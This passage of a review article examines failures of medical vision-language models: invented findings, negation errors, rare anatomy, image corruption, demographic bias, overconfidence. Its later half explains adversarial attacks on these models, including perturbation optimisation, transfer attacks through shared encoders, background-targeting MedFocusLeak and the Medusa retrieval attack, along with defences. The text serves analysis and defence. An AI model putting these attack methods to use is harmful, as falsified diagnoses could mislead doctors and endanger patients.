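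Taken together, the six models tended to report common findings, such as lung opacity and pleural effusion, when they were absent, and to miss rare ones. They missed 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs), which can need urgent treatment.

Wang and Li didn't test LLaVA-Med. The nearest figure comes from the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, where LLaVA-Med answered yes for every film without the finding, excluding films for which it gave no answer. On a balanced set of 200 films, the four systems that did use the image, including a simple classifier, wrongly reported a finding in 40% to 49% of the films without it, compared with 14% and 26% for the two radiologists. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) reports that LLaVA-Med models hallucinate more in free text than general-purpose models but also mention more of the findings that are present. Both results could arise if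 the LLaVA-Med models simply list more findings.

As a remedy, Wang and Li tested a vote among the six models. It reduced invented findings by up to 84.8% without retraining, but it also increased omissions. A vote among three of the models worked about as well. Voting removes errors that only one model makes, so it helps least where the models tend to make the same errors. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT, for example, both tend to answer yes, and their errors mostly overlapped.

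Wang and Li also found that replies with errors averaged 1,297 characters, while those without errors averaged 402. They suggest using length as a warning sign. Some of the difference in length must come from the prompts, since yes/no questions get short answers, which give the model less opportunity to err.

*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions about five types of medical image. Performance varied considerably with the type of image and question, and the differences among the best models weren't statistically significant. A hospital would therefore learn more from a model's results on the types of scan it uses than from the overall ranking.

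### "Effusion" and "no effusion"

The phrases "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Contrastive training does little to teach a model to separate them, because a batch seldom contains two captions that differ only in the word "no". The text encoder can ignore that word and still achieve a low loss.

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that contrastive models often give affirmative and negated sentences nearly the same embedding. On one set of ordinary photographs, OpenAI's CLIP chose the right description out of four 82% of the time when that description stated what was present, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was absent.

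BiomedCLIP was also tested on two chest X-ray tasks. The first was to choose between "lung opacity" and "atelectasis", and the second was to choose between an image that shows lung opacity and one that does not. Accuracy was lower on the second task, by 15.8% for BiomedCLIP and by 33.2% for CONCH, a model for pathology slides. Negation may not explain the whole drop, because telling two diseases apart is a different problem from telling whether a disease is present.

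Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, removed this difficulty by expressing the same fact in two ways. For example, "no cardiomegaly" and "normal heart size" both mean that the heart is not enlarged. The researchers compiled such equivalents with two radiologists and used them to write paired multiple-choice questions from a pool of 6,965 chest X-ray studies. All seven medical contrastive models, including BiomedCLIP and PMC-CLIP, did worse with the negated wording. This is one of the few reliability tests to include PMC-CLIP.

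The simplest remedy is to avoid negation, as BiomedCLIP's pneumonia test did with the wording "normal lung". This doesn't work for every finding, and it doesn't help someone searching an archive for scans with "no pneumothorax".

Abbasi and colleagues also tried to correct the models by fine-tuning them on about a million image-text pairs made from MIMIC-CXR. Some pairs contain false descriptions that differ from the truth only in whether a finding is present, where it is or how severe it is. The researchers measured which layers of the text encoder respond most to negation and changed those layers most during fine-tuning. For the general-purpose CLIP, the accuracy gap between affirmative and negated wording shrank from 15.4 to 2.8 points.

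BiomedCLIP improved less from this training than CLIP did. Given five to seven descriptions that differed in such details, BiomedCLIP chose the right one 46.5% of the time before the training and 52.7% afterwards, while CLIP rose from 24.6% to 55.6%. Both models were still wrong almost half the time. The training and test descriptions came from the same process, so performance on real reports could be lower.

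Generative models also handle negation poorly, at least outside medicine. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 general-purpose models on 7,379 negated questions and found that they performed substantially worse than on the original versions. Accuracy first fell as models got larger and then rose, so the largest models may eventually overcome the problem.

### Rare anatomy

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models detect unusual anatomy, such as a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys join at the bottom. About one person in 500 has one. The study used 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 matching images of typical anatomy, covering 20 body regions and seven types of imaging. Its 34 questions were deliberately simple, such as how many kidneys or fingers an image shows, or which side the heart points to. The correct answer to each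 question differed between the unusual and typical anatomy.

Across 25 models, average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy. Four of the models were medical, but none was PMC-CLIP, BiomedCLIP or LLaVA-Med. The last column below shows the share of images of unusual anatomy for which the model gave the answer that would be right for a typical person.

| | Typical anatomy | Unusual anatomy | Typical answer given for unusual anatomy |
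|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 43.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% |
| MedGemma (4B) | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Lingshu-7B | 42.9% | 11.1% | 36.0% |

As expected, the models often reported typical anatomy when the image showed something unusual. They reported two separate kidneys for 96% of the images of a single fused kidney, and five fingers for 74% of the hands with more. MedGemma has the same architecture as Gemma, but scored 26 points higher on typical anatomy and four points lower on unusual anatomy. Medical training seems to have taught it what bodies usually look like without improving its ability to notice exceptions.

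Mayer and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Larger models.** In the Qwen3-VL family, going from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy on unusual anatomy from 25.0% to only 25.9%.
- **A warning in the prompt.** Mentioning that the image might show rare anatomy improved seven of eight models by 4 to 14 points and made the other worse by 6.
- **More reasoning.** Giving three models more time to reason changed their accuracy on unusual anatomy by at most four points.
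- **An "unsure" option.** Leading models chose it for only 2.5% of the unusual images.
- **Marking the anatomy.** Two models had to draw a box around each organ or structure they counted, but the gap remained.

When the prompt instead suggested unusual anatomy, the models began to fail on typical images, because their answers followed the prompt's suggestion. When asked only whether anything was atypical, they answered yes for most images, both typical and unusual. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at naming the relevant variant, but did so in only 34.1% of the unusual images it flagged.

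The models could be failing to extract the right details from the image, or the language model could be overriding those details. Mayer and colleagues found some evidence for both. On questions about clinical decisions, three models did better on unusual anatomy than on typical. The models tended to choose the more cautious option, which happened to be correct for the unusual cases.

The benchmark is small and uses single slices of CT and MRI scans. Its images came from public sources, so some models may have seen them in training, but that should have made the test easier. The medical students had little radiology experience and looked at the same images, so poor image quality can't explain the gap. The models date from 2025, and their successors may do better. But larger models and longer reasoning didn't improve results, which suggests that general progress alone might not be enough.

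### Noise, blur and different scanners

Hospital images can be noisy, blurred by movement, too dark or damaged by compression. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) simulated such faults in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*. Their benchmark, MediMeta-C, applies seven kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to five sets of medical images. They also used MedMNIST-C, an earlier benchmark of the same kind with smaller images.

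They compared each model's errors with those of OpenAI's CLIP. If E is a model's error rate for corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{model}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{CLIP}}}$$

The table gives each model's score on clean images and its average score over the seven corruptions in MediMeta-C. Lower scores are better, and CLIP always scores 100.

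| Images | BiomedCLIP, clean | BiomedCLIP, corrupted | RobustMedCLIP, clean | RobustMedCLIP, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 111.2 | 112.4 | 24.3 | 70.1 |
| Mammograms | 90.1 | 88.9 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 100.0 | 98.4 | 62.6 | 78.0 |
| Retina photographs | 364.0 | 372.3 | 95.0 | 134.1 |
| Retina scans (OCT) | 104.8 | 103.7 | 42.7 | 69.0 |

These relative scores don't support Imam and colleagues' conclusion that BiomedCLIP and similar models degrade severely under corruption. If noise doubled the error rates of both CLIP and BiomedCLIP, BiomedCLIP's score would stay the same. Its clean and corrupted scores are almost equal, so corruption increases its error rate by about the same factor as CLIP's. BiomedCLIP makes more than three times as many errors as CLIP on both clean and corrupted retina photographs.

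RobustMedCLIP, the remedy they tested, is a version of BiomedCLIP with small added matrices in the image encoder, trained on 10% of the clean training images. It makes far fewer errors than BiomedCLIP on all five sets. Much of the gain probably comes from learning the tasks, because RobustMedCLIP had labelled examples and BiomedCLIP had none. The advantage also shrinks when the images get worse. On chest X-rays, RobustMedCLIP makes 37% fewer errors than CLIP when the images are clean, but only 8% fewer when they have random (Gaussian) noise. On MedMNIST-C, it does worse than BiomedCLIP on breast images and retina photographs.

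Adding artificial noise to images is also a poor way to test how a model handles a different scanner. Manufacturers process images differently, and hospitals use different settings and patient positions, so a model may make errors on clean images from an unfamiliar machine that it wouldn't make on blurred images from a familiar one. Measuring this would require comparing scans from several machines, ideally of similar patients, which Imam and colleagues did not do.

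### Differences between patient groups

A model with good average accuracy may miss disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with CheXzero, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, on five datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The main measure was underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients that the model labels healthy.

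CheXzero performed about as well as radiologists overall, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 on three findings. But on the MIMIC chest X-rays, it underdiagnosed women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 more often than others, and it underdiagnosed Black women even more often. Among women who were ill, it was about 20 percentage points more likely to label X-rays clear for those aged 18 to 40 than for those over 80. On 666 X-rays that three radiologists had also read, the gaps between groups were larger for the model than for the radiologists.

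In the Spanish collection, underdiagnosis rates differed by more than five percentage points between men and women for 31 of 48 findings, and by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45. Some of the extreme values are unreliable. For tracheostomy tubes, the gap between age groups was 100 points, but only 163 films showed a tube, and presumably few of those patients were young.

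One possible mechanism is that the model detects the patient's sex, age and race as well as disease. Yang, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CheXzero's internal representation of each X-ray. It recognised women with an AUC of 0.92, people aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Radiologists were barely better than chance at recognising race. If young people in the training data are usually healthy, a model that detects youth may give young patients lower disease scores.

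The errors fit this explanation. Groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms, as expected if the model gave them lower scores but used the same cut-off for everyone. Separate cut-offs might then reduce the gap, but they would produce more false alarms in the groups the model now underdiagnoses.

Yang, Liu and colleagues found similar results with a second model but reported none for PMC-CLIP, BiomedCLIP or LLaVA-Med. These three were trained on journal figures, so their biases could differ in size or kind.

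The evidence for newer models is mixed. In the 2026 audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, each system's accuracy on the main questions differed by at most 5.9 points between men and women. This is only partly reassuring, because even equal accuracy can hide more missed disease in one group and more false alarms in the other.

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025, on 286 teaching cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. With a basic prompt, there were ten significant differences in accuracy between groups, and in four of them accuracy was lower for Black patients. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, no difference was significant. This remedy is easy to apply, but differences too small for the test to detect may remain.

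### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group b, and weights each gap by the group's share of all N predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

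*Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that BiomedCLIP was overconfident on two sets of chest X-rays. On the COVID-19 X-rays, its average confidence was 95.0% and its accuracy was 84.4%. On the RSNA X-rays, its average confidence was 79.0% and its accuracy was 49.7%. BiomedCLIP's developers had reported 79.0% accuracy on RSNA, but the two RSNA tests may have used different descriptions or classes.

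A contrastive model can be very confident on weak grounds because its confidence depends on the temperature, a setting that does not affect its accuracy. In the earlier pneumonia example, raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.03 would lower the confidence from 95% to 73%, but the model would still choose the same description.

Generative models can also generate a confidence estimate as text, but these estimates are often no more reliable. Wang and Li prompted each model for a confidence figure. Qwen2-VL reported 100% confidence in 89% of its replies, and 73.6% of those replies contained an error. GPT-5.1 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for BiomedCLIP and 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash.

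Confidence is also a poor guide to whether a model used the image. When Lotfinia and colleagues covered the marked finding, some of MedGemma 1.5's correct answers changed. The model's average confidence was 95.0% for those answers and 99.7% for the correct answers that stayed the same. A doctor who trusted only the most confident answers would therefore not be selecting those that depended on the finding.

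Some training makes the problem worse. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) describes a version of MedGemma trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. This version reported complete confidence on all 1,061 test examples, so its confidence gave no indication of which answers were correct.

Overconfidence is easier to correct than most of the other failures. Platt scaling uses labelled cases to fit a curve that converts a model's raw confidence into the accuracy observed at that confidence. In tests of three model families, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that this worked better than changing how the model was asked for its confidence. Platt scaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones when their raw confidence is the same. Adding signals from a separate hallucination detector also helped with this,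 especially on open-ended questions.

Models can also be calibrated during training. *MVC-Bench* (2026), which covers more than 1,638 experiments on medical image classification, proposes a training penalty that gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in 10 of 12 settings when the test images resembled the training images. When they differed, the penalty was still competitive but no longer clearly the best.

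Even a corrected model can mislead if the disease is rarer in the hospital than in the test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of patients with a disease and correctly clears 95% of those without it. These figures are invented, and are better than most of the results above. The table shows how the model would perform on three groups of 10,000 patients.

| Patients with the disease | Correct positive results | False alarms | Accuracy | Share of positive results that are correct |
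|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 250 | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 450 | 94.5% | 66.7% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 95.0% | 15.4% |

The model is the same in every row. As the disease gets rarer, accuracy rises slightly because most patients are healthy and the model clears most of them. But when only 1% of patients are ill, about five out of six positive results are false.

The last column is the positive predictive value. It depends on sensitivity (the share of ill patients that the model recognises), specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears) and prevalence (the share of patients who are ill):

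$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

Researchers often build test sets with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, as in the first row. Someone who calibrated the model on such a set would conclude that a positive result is right 95% of the time. In a screening programme where 1% of people have the disease, a positive result would be right 15% of the time. A hospital therefore has to calibrate a model on its own patients, and recalibrate it if it starts using the model on a different group.

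## Small image changes that alter the diagnosis

An attacker can deliberately cause the kinds of error that models make by accident. One way is an adversarial perturbation, which is the solution to an optimisation problem. Given an image x with correct answer y, the attacker looks for the change δ that increases the model's error L the most while no pixel j moves by more than a set bound ε:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } j$$

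The bound keeps the change hard to see. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "normal", instead looks for the change that makes that answer most likely.

### Why tiny changes add up

A hypothetical encoder turns a 224-by-224-pixel X-ray into an embedding of only two numbers. The model answers "pneumonia" if the first number is larger and "normal" if the second is. One X-ray has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), so the answer is pneumonia. Changing a single pixel from black (0) to white (1) would move the first number by only 0.001, up or down depending on the pixel, and the second by the same amount in the opposite direction.

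Now an attacker changes every pixel by 0.004, about one step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The attacker makes each pixel brighter or darker, whichever lowers the embedding's first number. Each pixel shifts the embedding's two numbers by only 0.000004, but all 50,176 pixels together shift them by 0.2. The embedding becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the answer becomes "normal", although the two X-rays look the same.

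Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect, moving each number by less than 0.001, because most of the pixel changes would cancel out. The typical sum of random steps grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the attacker's change is about 224 times as effective.

For very small changes to an image, an encoder behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values. Anyone who has its parameters can therefore calculate whether to raise or lower each value to alter the output.

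*Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) compared optimised and random image changes on a variant of LLaVA-Med. The variant replaces the standard CLIP image encoder with MedITok, an openly released encoder that turns an image into codes from a fixed list. The test covered 99 answers about X-rays, retina photographs and skin images. After optimised changes, only 1% of the answers were still correct. The model reported advanced diabetic eye disease in a healthy retina, called a malignant skin lesion benign and described another retina as an abdomen with a liver. Random changes within the same size limit were harmless. A third kind of change altered nearly all the codes, but 98% of the answers stayed correct, evidently because it moved the embedding only about half as far as the optimised changes did.

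An attacker can also choose which embedding an altered image gets. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested MIL-VT, a vision transformer for retina images. They altered retina photographs so that their embeddings matched those of photographs with a different diagnosis. The pictures looked unchanged, but accuracy fell from 81.3% to about 5%, and roughly three-quarters of the altered images got the diagnosis of the image they were matched to. BiomedCLIP's image encoder is also a vision transformer, but Shams and colleagues didn't test it.

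### Why shared encoders help attackers

A black-box attacker can estimate the best image change by querying the target model many times, or can prepare the change on another model and hope it also works on the target. The second method, called a transfer attack, is much less reliable. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compares both methods with white-box attacks on a version of CLIP that classifies small everyday photographs. The white-box attacks that refined the change over many steps left 0% of the answers correct, compared with about 18% for query attacks and 60% to 70% for transfer attacks.

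An image change designed to fool one model is more likely to fool another if both contain the same encoder. LLaVA-Med uses CLIP's public image encoder unaltered, so a change computed on that encoder produces the same wrong embeddings inside LLaVA-Med, as long as both models preprocess the image the same way. In Loughzali and colleagues' test, the attack used only MedITok's public parameters, without access to the question, the answer or the language model.

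Models with different encoders may share some weaknesses, because similar training and data can teach them to rely on similar image features. Attackers exploit this by designing one image change against several public models at once.

But a failed image encoder doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes attacks on LLaVA, the model LLaVA-Med was built from. The strongest version of one attack cut the encoder's accuracy from 42.9% to 0.9%, but LLaVA's accuracy on science questions fell only from 71.6% to 64.8%. The attack worked best when the question was about the object it targeted. Many of the science questions can probably also be answered without the picture.

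Changes to an image can't mislead a medical model that ignores the image, as LLaVA-Med did in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues. A good score under attack can therefore be a sign that the model isn't using the image.

### MedFocusLeak

*When Background Matters* introduced MedFocusLeak, a transfer attack, in April 2026. The attack changes only the background of an image and leaves the part that matters for diagnosis untouched. The changes give the background an embedding that fits a false finding. They also shift the model's attention (the weights that set how much each part of the image contributes to the answer) away from the lesion. The researchers prepared the changes on four general-purpose CLIP models and tested them on six other models, using 1,000 public images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, ultrasound and skin photographs.

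A GPT-4 model compared each model's descriptions of the original and altered images and scored the change from 0 to 1. A high score required a plausible change in an important diagnostic detail, such as mild narrowing becoming severe. The score was near zero if the description switched to another type of scan or introduced unrelated findings.

| Target | Type | Judged score |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL-8B | General, open | 0.79 |
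| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General, open | 0.75 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | Medical, open | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General, closed | 0.43 to 0.52, depending on image type |
| GPT-5 | General, closed | 0.46 to 0.51, depending on image type |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical, open | 0.35 to 0.44, depending on image type |

In the judge's instructions, 0.7 to 0.8 means a successful attack and 0.4 to 0.6 a partial or ambiguous one, so a score of 0.79 doesn't mean that 79% of the attacks worked, and the average results for GPT-5 and Gemini are ambiguous at best. A model's average can also combine very different scores. BioMedLlama-Vision scored 0.93 on MRI and 0.29 on mammograms. GPT-5's range in the table leaves out ultrasound because the paper labels that column "predicted", so it's unclear whether anyone measured it.

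The judge also scored how much the description changed rather than whether it was wrong, so the attack could get a high score even if the model misread the original image and read the altered one correctly. The paper compares MedFocusLeak with five other attacks but not with random noise, so it doesn't show how much random noise alone would have changed the descriptions.

There is better evidence that drawing attention to the background contributes to the effect. Without that part of the attack, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.55 on Qwen and from 0.46 to 0.27 on Gemini. Transfer to Gemini also depended on each of the four CLIP models. Leaving out any one of them lowered the Gemini score to 0.31 or less, and leaving out one lowered it to 0.04.

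Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated 30 cases for each type of image. They gave the altered descriptions 3.94 out of 5 for clinical harm, where 3 is mildly misleading and 5 is likely to cause a serious diagnostic error. They rated image quality 3.5, where 3 means the changes are noticeable but the image is still readable, and 5 means it is indistinguishable from the original. That score doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the attack is stealthy enough to deceive experts, though a busy doctor without the original for comparison might still miss the changes.

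### Tests on PMC-CLIP, BiomedCLIP and LLaVA-Med

MedFocusLeak wasn't tested on any of these three models. The most direct test of them is *Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an attack on a system that looks up similar cases before it writes a report. PMC-CLIP or BiomedCLIP compares the patient's X-ray with 2,000 stored reports, half on pneumonia and half normal, and retrieves the five closest. LLaVA-Med then writes a report from the X-ray and the retrieved text.

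The researchers started with 100 chest X-rays that the system classified as normal and tried to make it report pneumonia. They used a transfer attack, preparing the image changes on other public models. A language model judged whether each report described pneumonia, a much simpler question than the one in the MedFocusLeak test. Its judgments matched those of medical annotators on 96.6% of 500 reports.

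| Largest change to any pixel, as a share of the brightness range | PMC-CLIP, Medusa | PMC-CLIP, two older attacks | BiomedCLIP, Medusa | BiomedCLIP, two older attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 98% | 95–96% | 48% | 27–31% |
| 3% | 98% | 93–96% | 66% | 27–31% |
| 13% | 99% | 97–98% | 93% | 28–39% |

Larger changes and better attacks succeeded more often against BiomedCLIP, as one would expect. But every attack on PMC-CLIP worked almost every time, even with the smallest changes, which is strange. Shang and colleagues take this as a sign that PMC-CLIP is less robust, and they may be right. Another possibility is that almost any disturbance, including random noise, makes this retriever favour pneumonia reports. A test with random noise would show which explanation is correct, but they didn't report one.

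It is also unclear how well the results apply to the public models, because Shang and colleagues fine-tuned the retrievers first and describe BiomedCLIP as having a larger image encoder than the version Microsoft released has. Replacing LLaVA-Med with plain LLaVA gave broadly similar results (90% with PMC-CLIP and 57% with BiomedCLIP at the middle size), so the test shows more about the retrievers than about LLaVA-Med.

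Two white-box tests of BiomedCLIP support different conclusions. *Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise in Pre-trained Medical Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that an attack raised the similarity between images and a wrong caption from 0.174 to 0.312. If these are ordinary cosine similarities, the rise is large, because a gap of 0.03 was enough for a score of 95% in the pneumonia example at the start. But the diagnosis changes only if the wrong caption scores higher than the right one, and the reported similarities don't show whether it did.

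*How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) reports more reassuring results for microscope images. The smallest changes had little effect on any model, and larger ones lowered accuracy by up to 14% and 20%. BiomedCLIP was among the least affected models, but this may be because the test used a weak, single-step attack, which calculates the change once and doesn't refine it. In the CLIP comparison above, a single-step attack left 35% of the answers correct, while multi-step attacks left none.

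Training an encoder on medical images doesn't seem to protect it from these attacks. Loughzali and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could diagnose from the output of MedITok and of UniTok, which has the same design but was trained on general images. Under attack, MedITok's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.24, while UniTok's fell from 0.91 to 0.72. Other differences in training may have contributed to the gap.

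### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train the model on attacked images. For each training image, the software first finds a harmful change, then adjusts the model's parameters θ so that the model answers correctly anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \text{average over images of} \left[\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem described at the start of this section, and the outer part is ordinary training. As the model improves, the old image changes stop altering its output, so the software has to keep finding new ones.

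In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model, on about 89,000 medical image-question pairs from OmniMedVQA. They did this in two stages, first with correct example answers and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded good reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, no fine-tuning | 68.8% | 54.4% |
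| Qwen3-VL-4B, no fine-tuning | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, ordinary fine-tuning | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, SafeMed-R1 | 91.5% | 84.5% |

SafeMed-R1 scores 84.45% under attack, 59 points higher than the same model after ordinary fine-tuning but only 25 points higher than the model before any fine-tuning. On normal images, it scores less than three points below the ordinarily fine-tuned model. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much more accurate but also much easier to attack, perhaps because it learned to rely on faint patterns specific to these datasets. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own scans could make it easier to attack without noticing, since a normal accuracy test would show only the improvement.

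Reasoning before answering also seems to help a little against attacks. A version of SafeMed-R1 that answered directly scored lower under attack (82.3%) than the version that reasoned first, but slightly higher on normal images.

Adversarial training typically lowers accuracy on normal images slightly. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) reports this drop in diagnostic models, and also reports that larger networks are more robust. Adversarial training also takes longer than ordinary fine-tuning. Pramana and colleagues schedule 192 hours per image type for it, compared with 144.

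Training a model against one kind of attack may not protect it against others. Pramana and colleagues tested SafeMed-R1 only against the family of attacks used in its training. Loughzali and colleagues fine-tuned four image encoders against one kind of attack, and the encoders resisted it well, with average AUCs of 0.80 to 0.92. Under two attacks with different objectives, the AUC fell to about zero for three of the four encoders, which means the classifier ranked nearly every sick patient below every healthy one. SafeMed-R1 may do better because its training targets the final answer, but only tests with other attacks could show that.

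### Randomised smoothing and what a certificate guarantees

Randomised smoothing protects against every possible change up to a certain size, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the copies agree strongly enough, a theorem gives a certified radius R within which no change can alter that answer:

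$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer, and p_B is the probability of the second most common. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33.

Treated as points in space, the noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the image. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud, but the region where the model answers "pneumonia" stays where it is. The defence works because an attacker has to push half the cloud out of that region to change the majority answer.

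The region could have any shape, but the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, because the region then loses points fastest. If 90% of the cloud starts inside such a boundary, the centre is 1.28σ from it. Any shorter shift leaves the centre inside, so more than half the copies still give "pneumonia". When there are only two possible answers, p_B is 10% and the formula gives the same distance, R = 1.28σ.

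The size of a shift is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so tiny changes add up here too. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise of σ = 0.25 with 99% agreement gives a radius of 0.58. The attack in the two-number example moved 50,176 pixels by 0.004 each, a shift of size 0.9. The certificate wouldn't cover it, even though the change is invisible. Covering it with the same agreement would take σ of almost 0.4, and noise that strong could easily hide a small nodule.

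A certified answer can still be wrong. Loughzali and colleagues tested a form of smoothing that adds the noise inside the encoder. For one encoder, they certified at least 98% of the answers on two datasets, but accuracy was exactly 50%, the same as guessing. A model that always gives the same answer would get perfect certificates. Each certificate also holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, because the software estimates the probabilities from a limited number of copies.

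Smoothing needs a model that can cope with noisy images, which most medical models can't. The usual remedies are to retrain the model on noisy images or to remove the noise first with a separate model, and both take a lot of data or computing. In *PromptSmooth*, Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues instead use prompt learning, which keeps the medical model frozen and trains only a few extra input vectors to help it handle the noise.

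The amount of computation required is another obstacle. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) puts the number of noisy copies per image in the thousands or even hundreds of thousands. Contrastive models add to the computation because users can change the descriptions, and each new set needs a new certificate. The paper's method saves time by reusing results from similar descriptions, but its fastest version sometimes gives a radius slightly larger than the true one, so it does not offer a strict guarantee.

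Generative models such as LLaVA-Med raise a further problem, since they may respond to two copies of an image with different sentences that mean the same thing. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, address this by sorting the responses into classes, such as harmful and harmless, and certifying the class. They also calculate that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies can be enough with little loss. For a radiology report, the classes might be "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The guarantee would then cover only that finding and would depend on correct sorting.

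SafeMed-R1 is also meant to use randomised smoothing when it answers questions, but Pramana and colleagues report no certified results and say that the method still requires a lot of computation for large models. The 84.45% figure comes from adversarial training.

### From the scanner to the model

Anyone who handles an image file on its way to the model could alter it, and so could someone who had broken into the hospital's archive or a supplier's software. It is probably easiest for a person who submits the image themselves, for example to an insurer or a public chatbot. Shang and colleagues suggest insurance fraud as a motive, since a patient could make a system produce a false diagnosis and use it as evidence for a claim.

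Many people who could alter a scan this way have simpler options. Someone who can write to an image archive, for example, could swap in another patient's scan. An adversarial perturbation is more useful than a swap mainly when a person will also look at the image and must not notice anything odd. But a radiologist who examines the altered X-ray can still see the pneumonia and overrule the model. The danger is therefore greatest when the model's output takes effect before anyone reads the image, such as when software decides which scans doctors look at first.

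The change also has to survive whatever happens to the file on the way. Resizing averages neighbouring pixels and compression discards fine detail, and both can weaken a carefully computed pattern. Shang and colleagues tested Medusa against four such treatments in the system with LLaVA-Med:

| Treatment of the image | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 52% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 55% |
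| Compression by a neural network | 57% |
| Cleaning by an image-generating model | 43% |

On unprocessed images, the attack had succeeded 63% to 98% of the time at the middle size, depending on the retriever. Ordinary processing therefore offers some protection, but not enough to rely on. It seems to weaken MedFocusLeak more. With added noise or compression, MedFocusLeak's score fell to about 0.51 on Qwen and 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision, which is close to the score for a failed attack in the judge's instructions.

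These tests probably overstate the protection, because the attackers hadn't prepared for the image treatment. An attacker who expects an image to be resized can look for a change that survives resizing. Preparation made a large difference when Loughzali and colleagues fine-tuned parts of their systems as a defence. The results looked good until they recalculated the attack against the defended systems. The AUC then fell to about zero for three of the four encoders.

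None of these experiments sent an altered image through a real hospital's scanner software, archive and viewer. Hospital X-rays are usually much larger than the 224 by 224 pixels that BiomedCLIP uses and have more than 256 brightness levels. An attacker who doesn't know how the software will shrink and convert them faces a harder task than an attacker in the laboratory.

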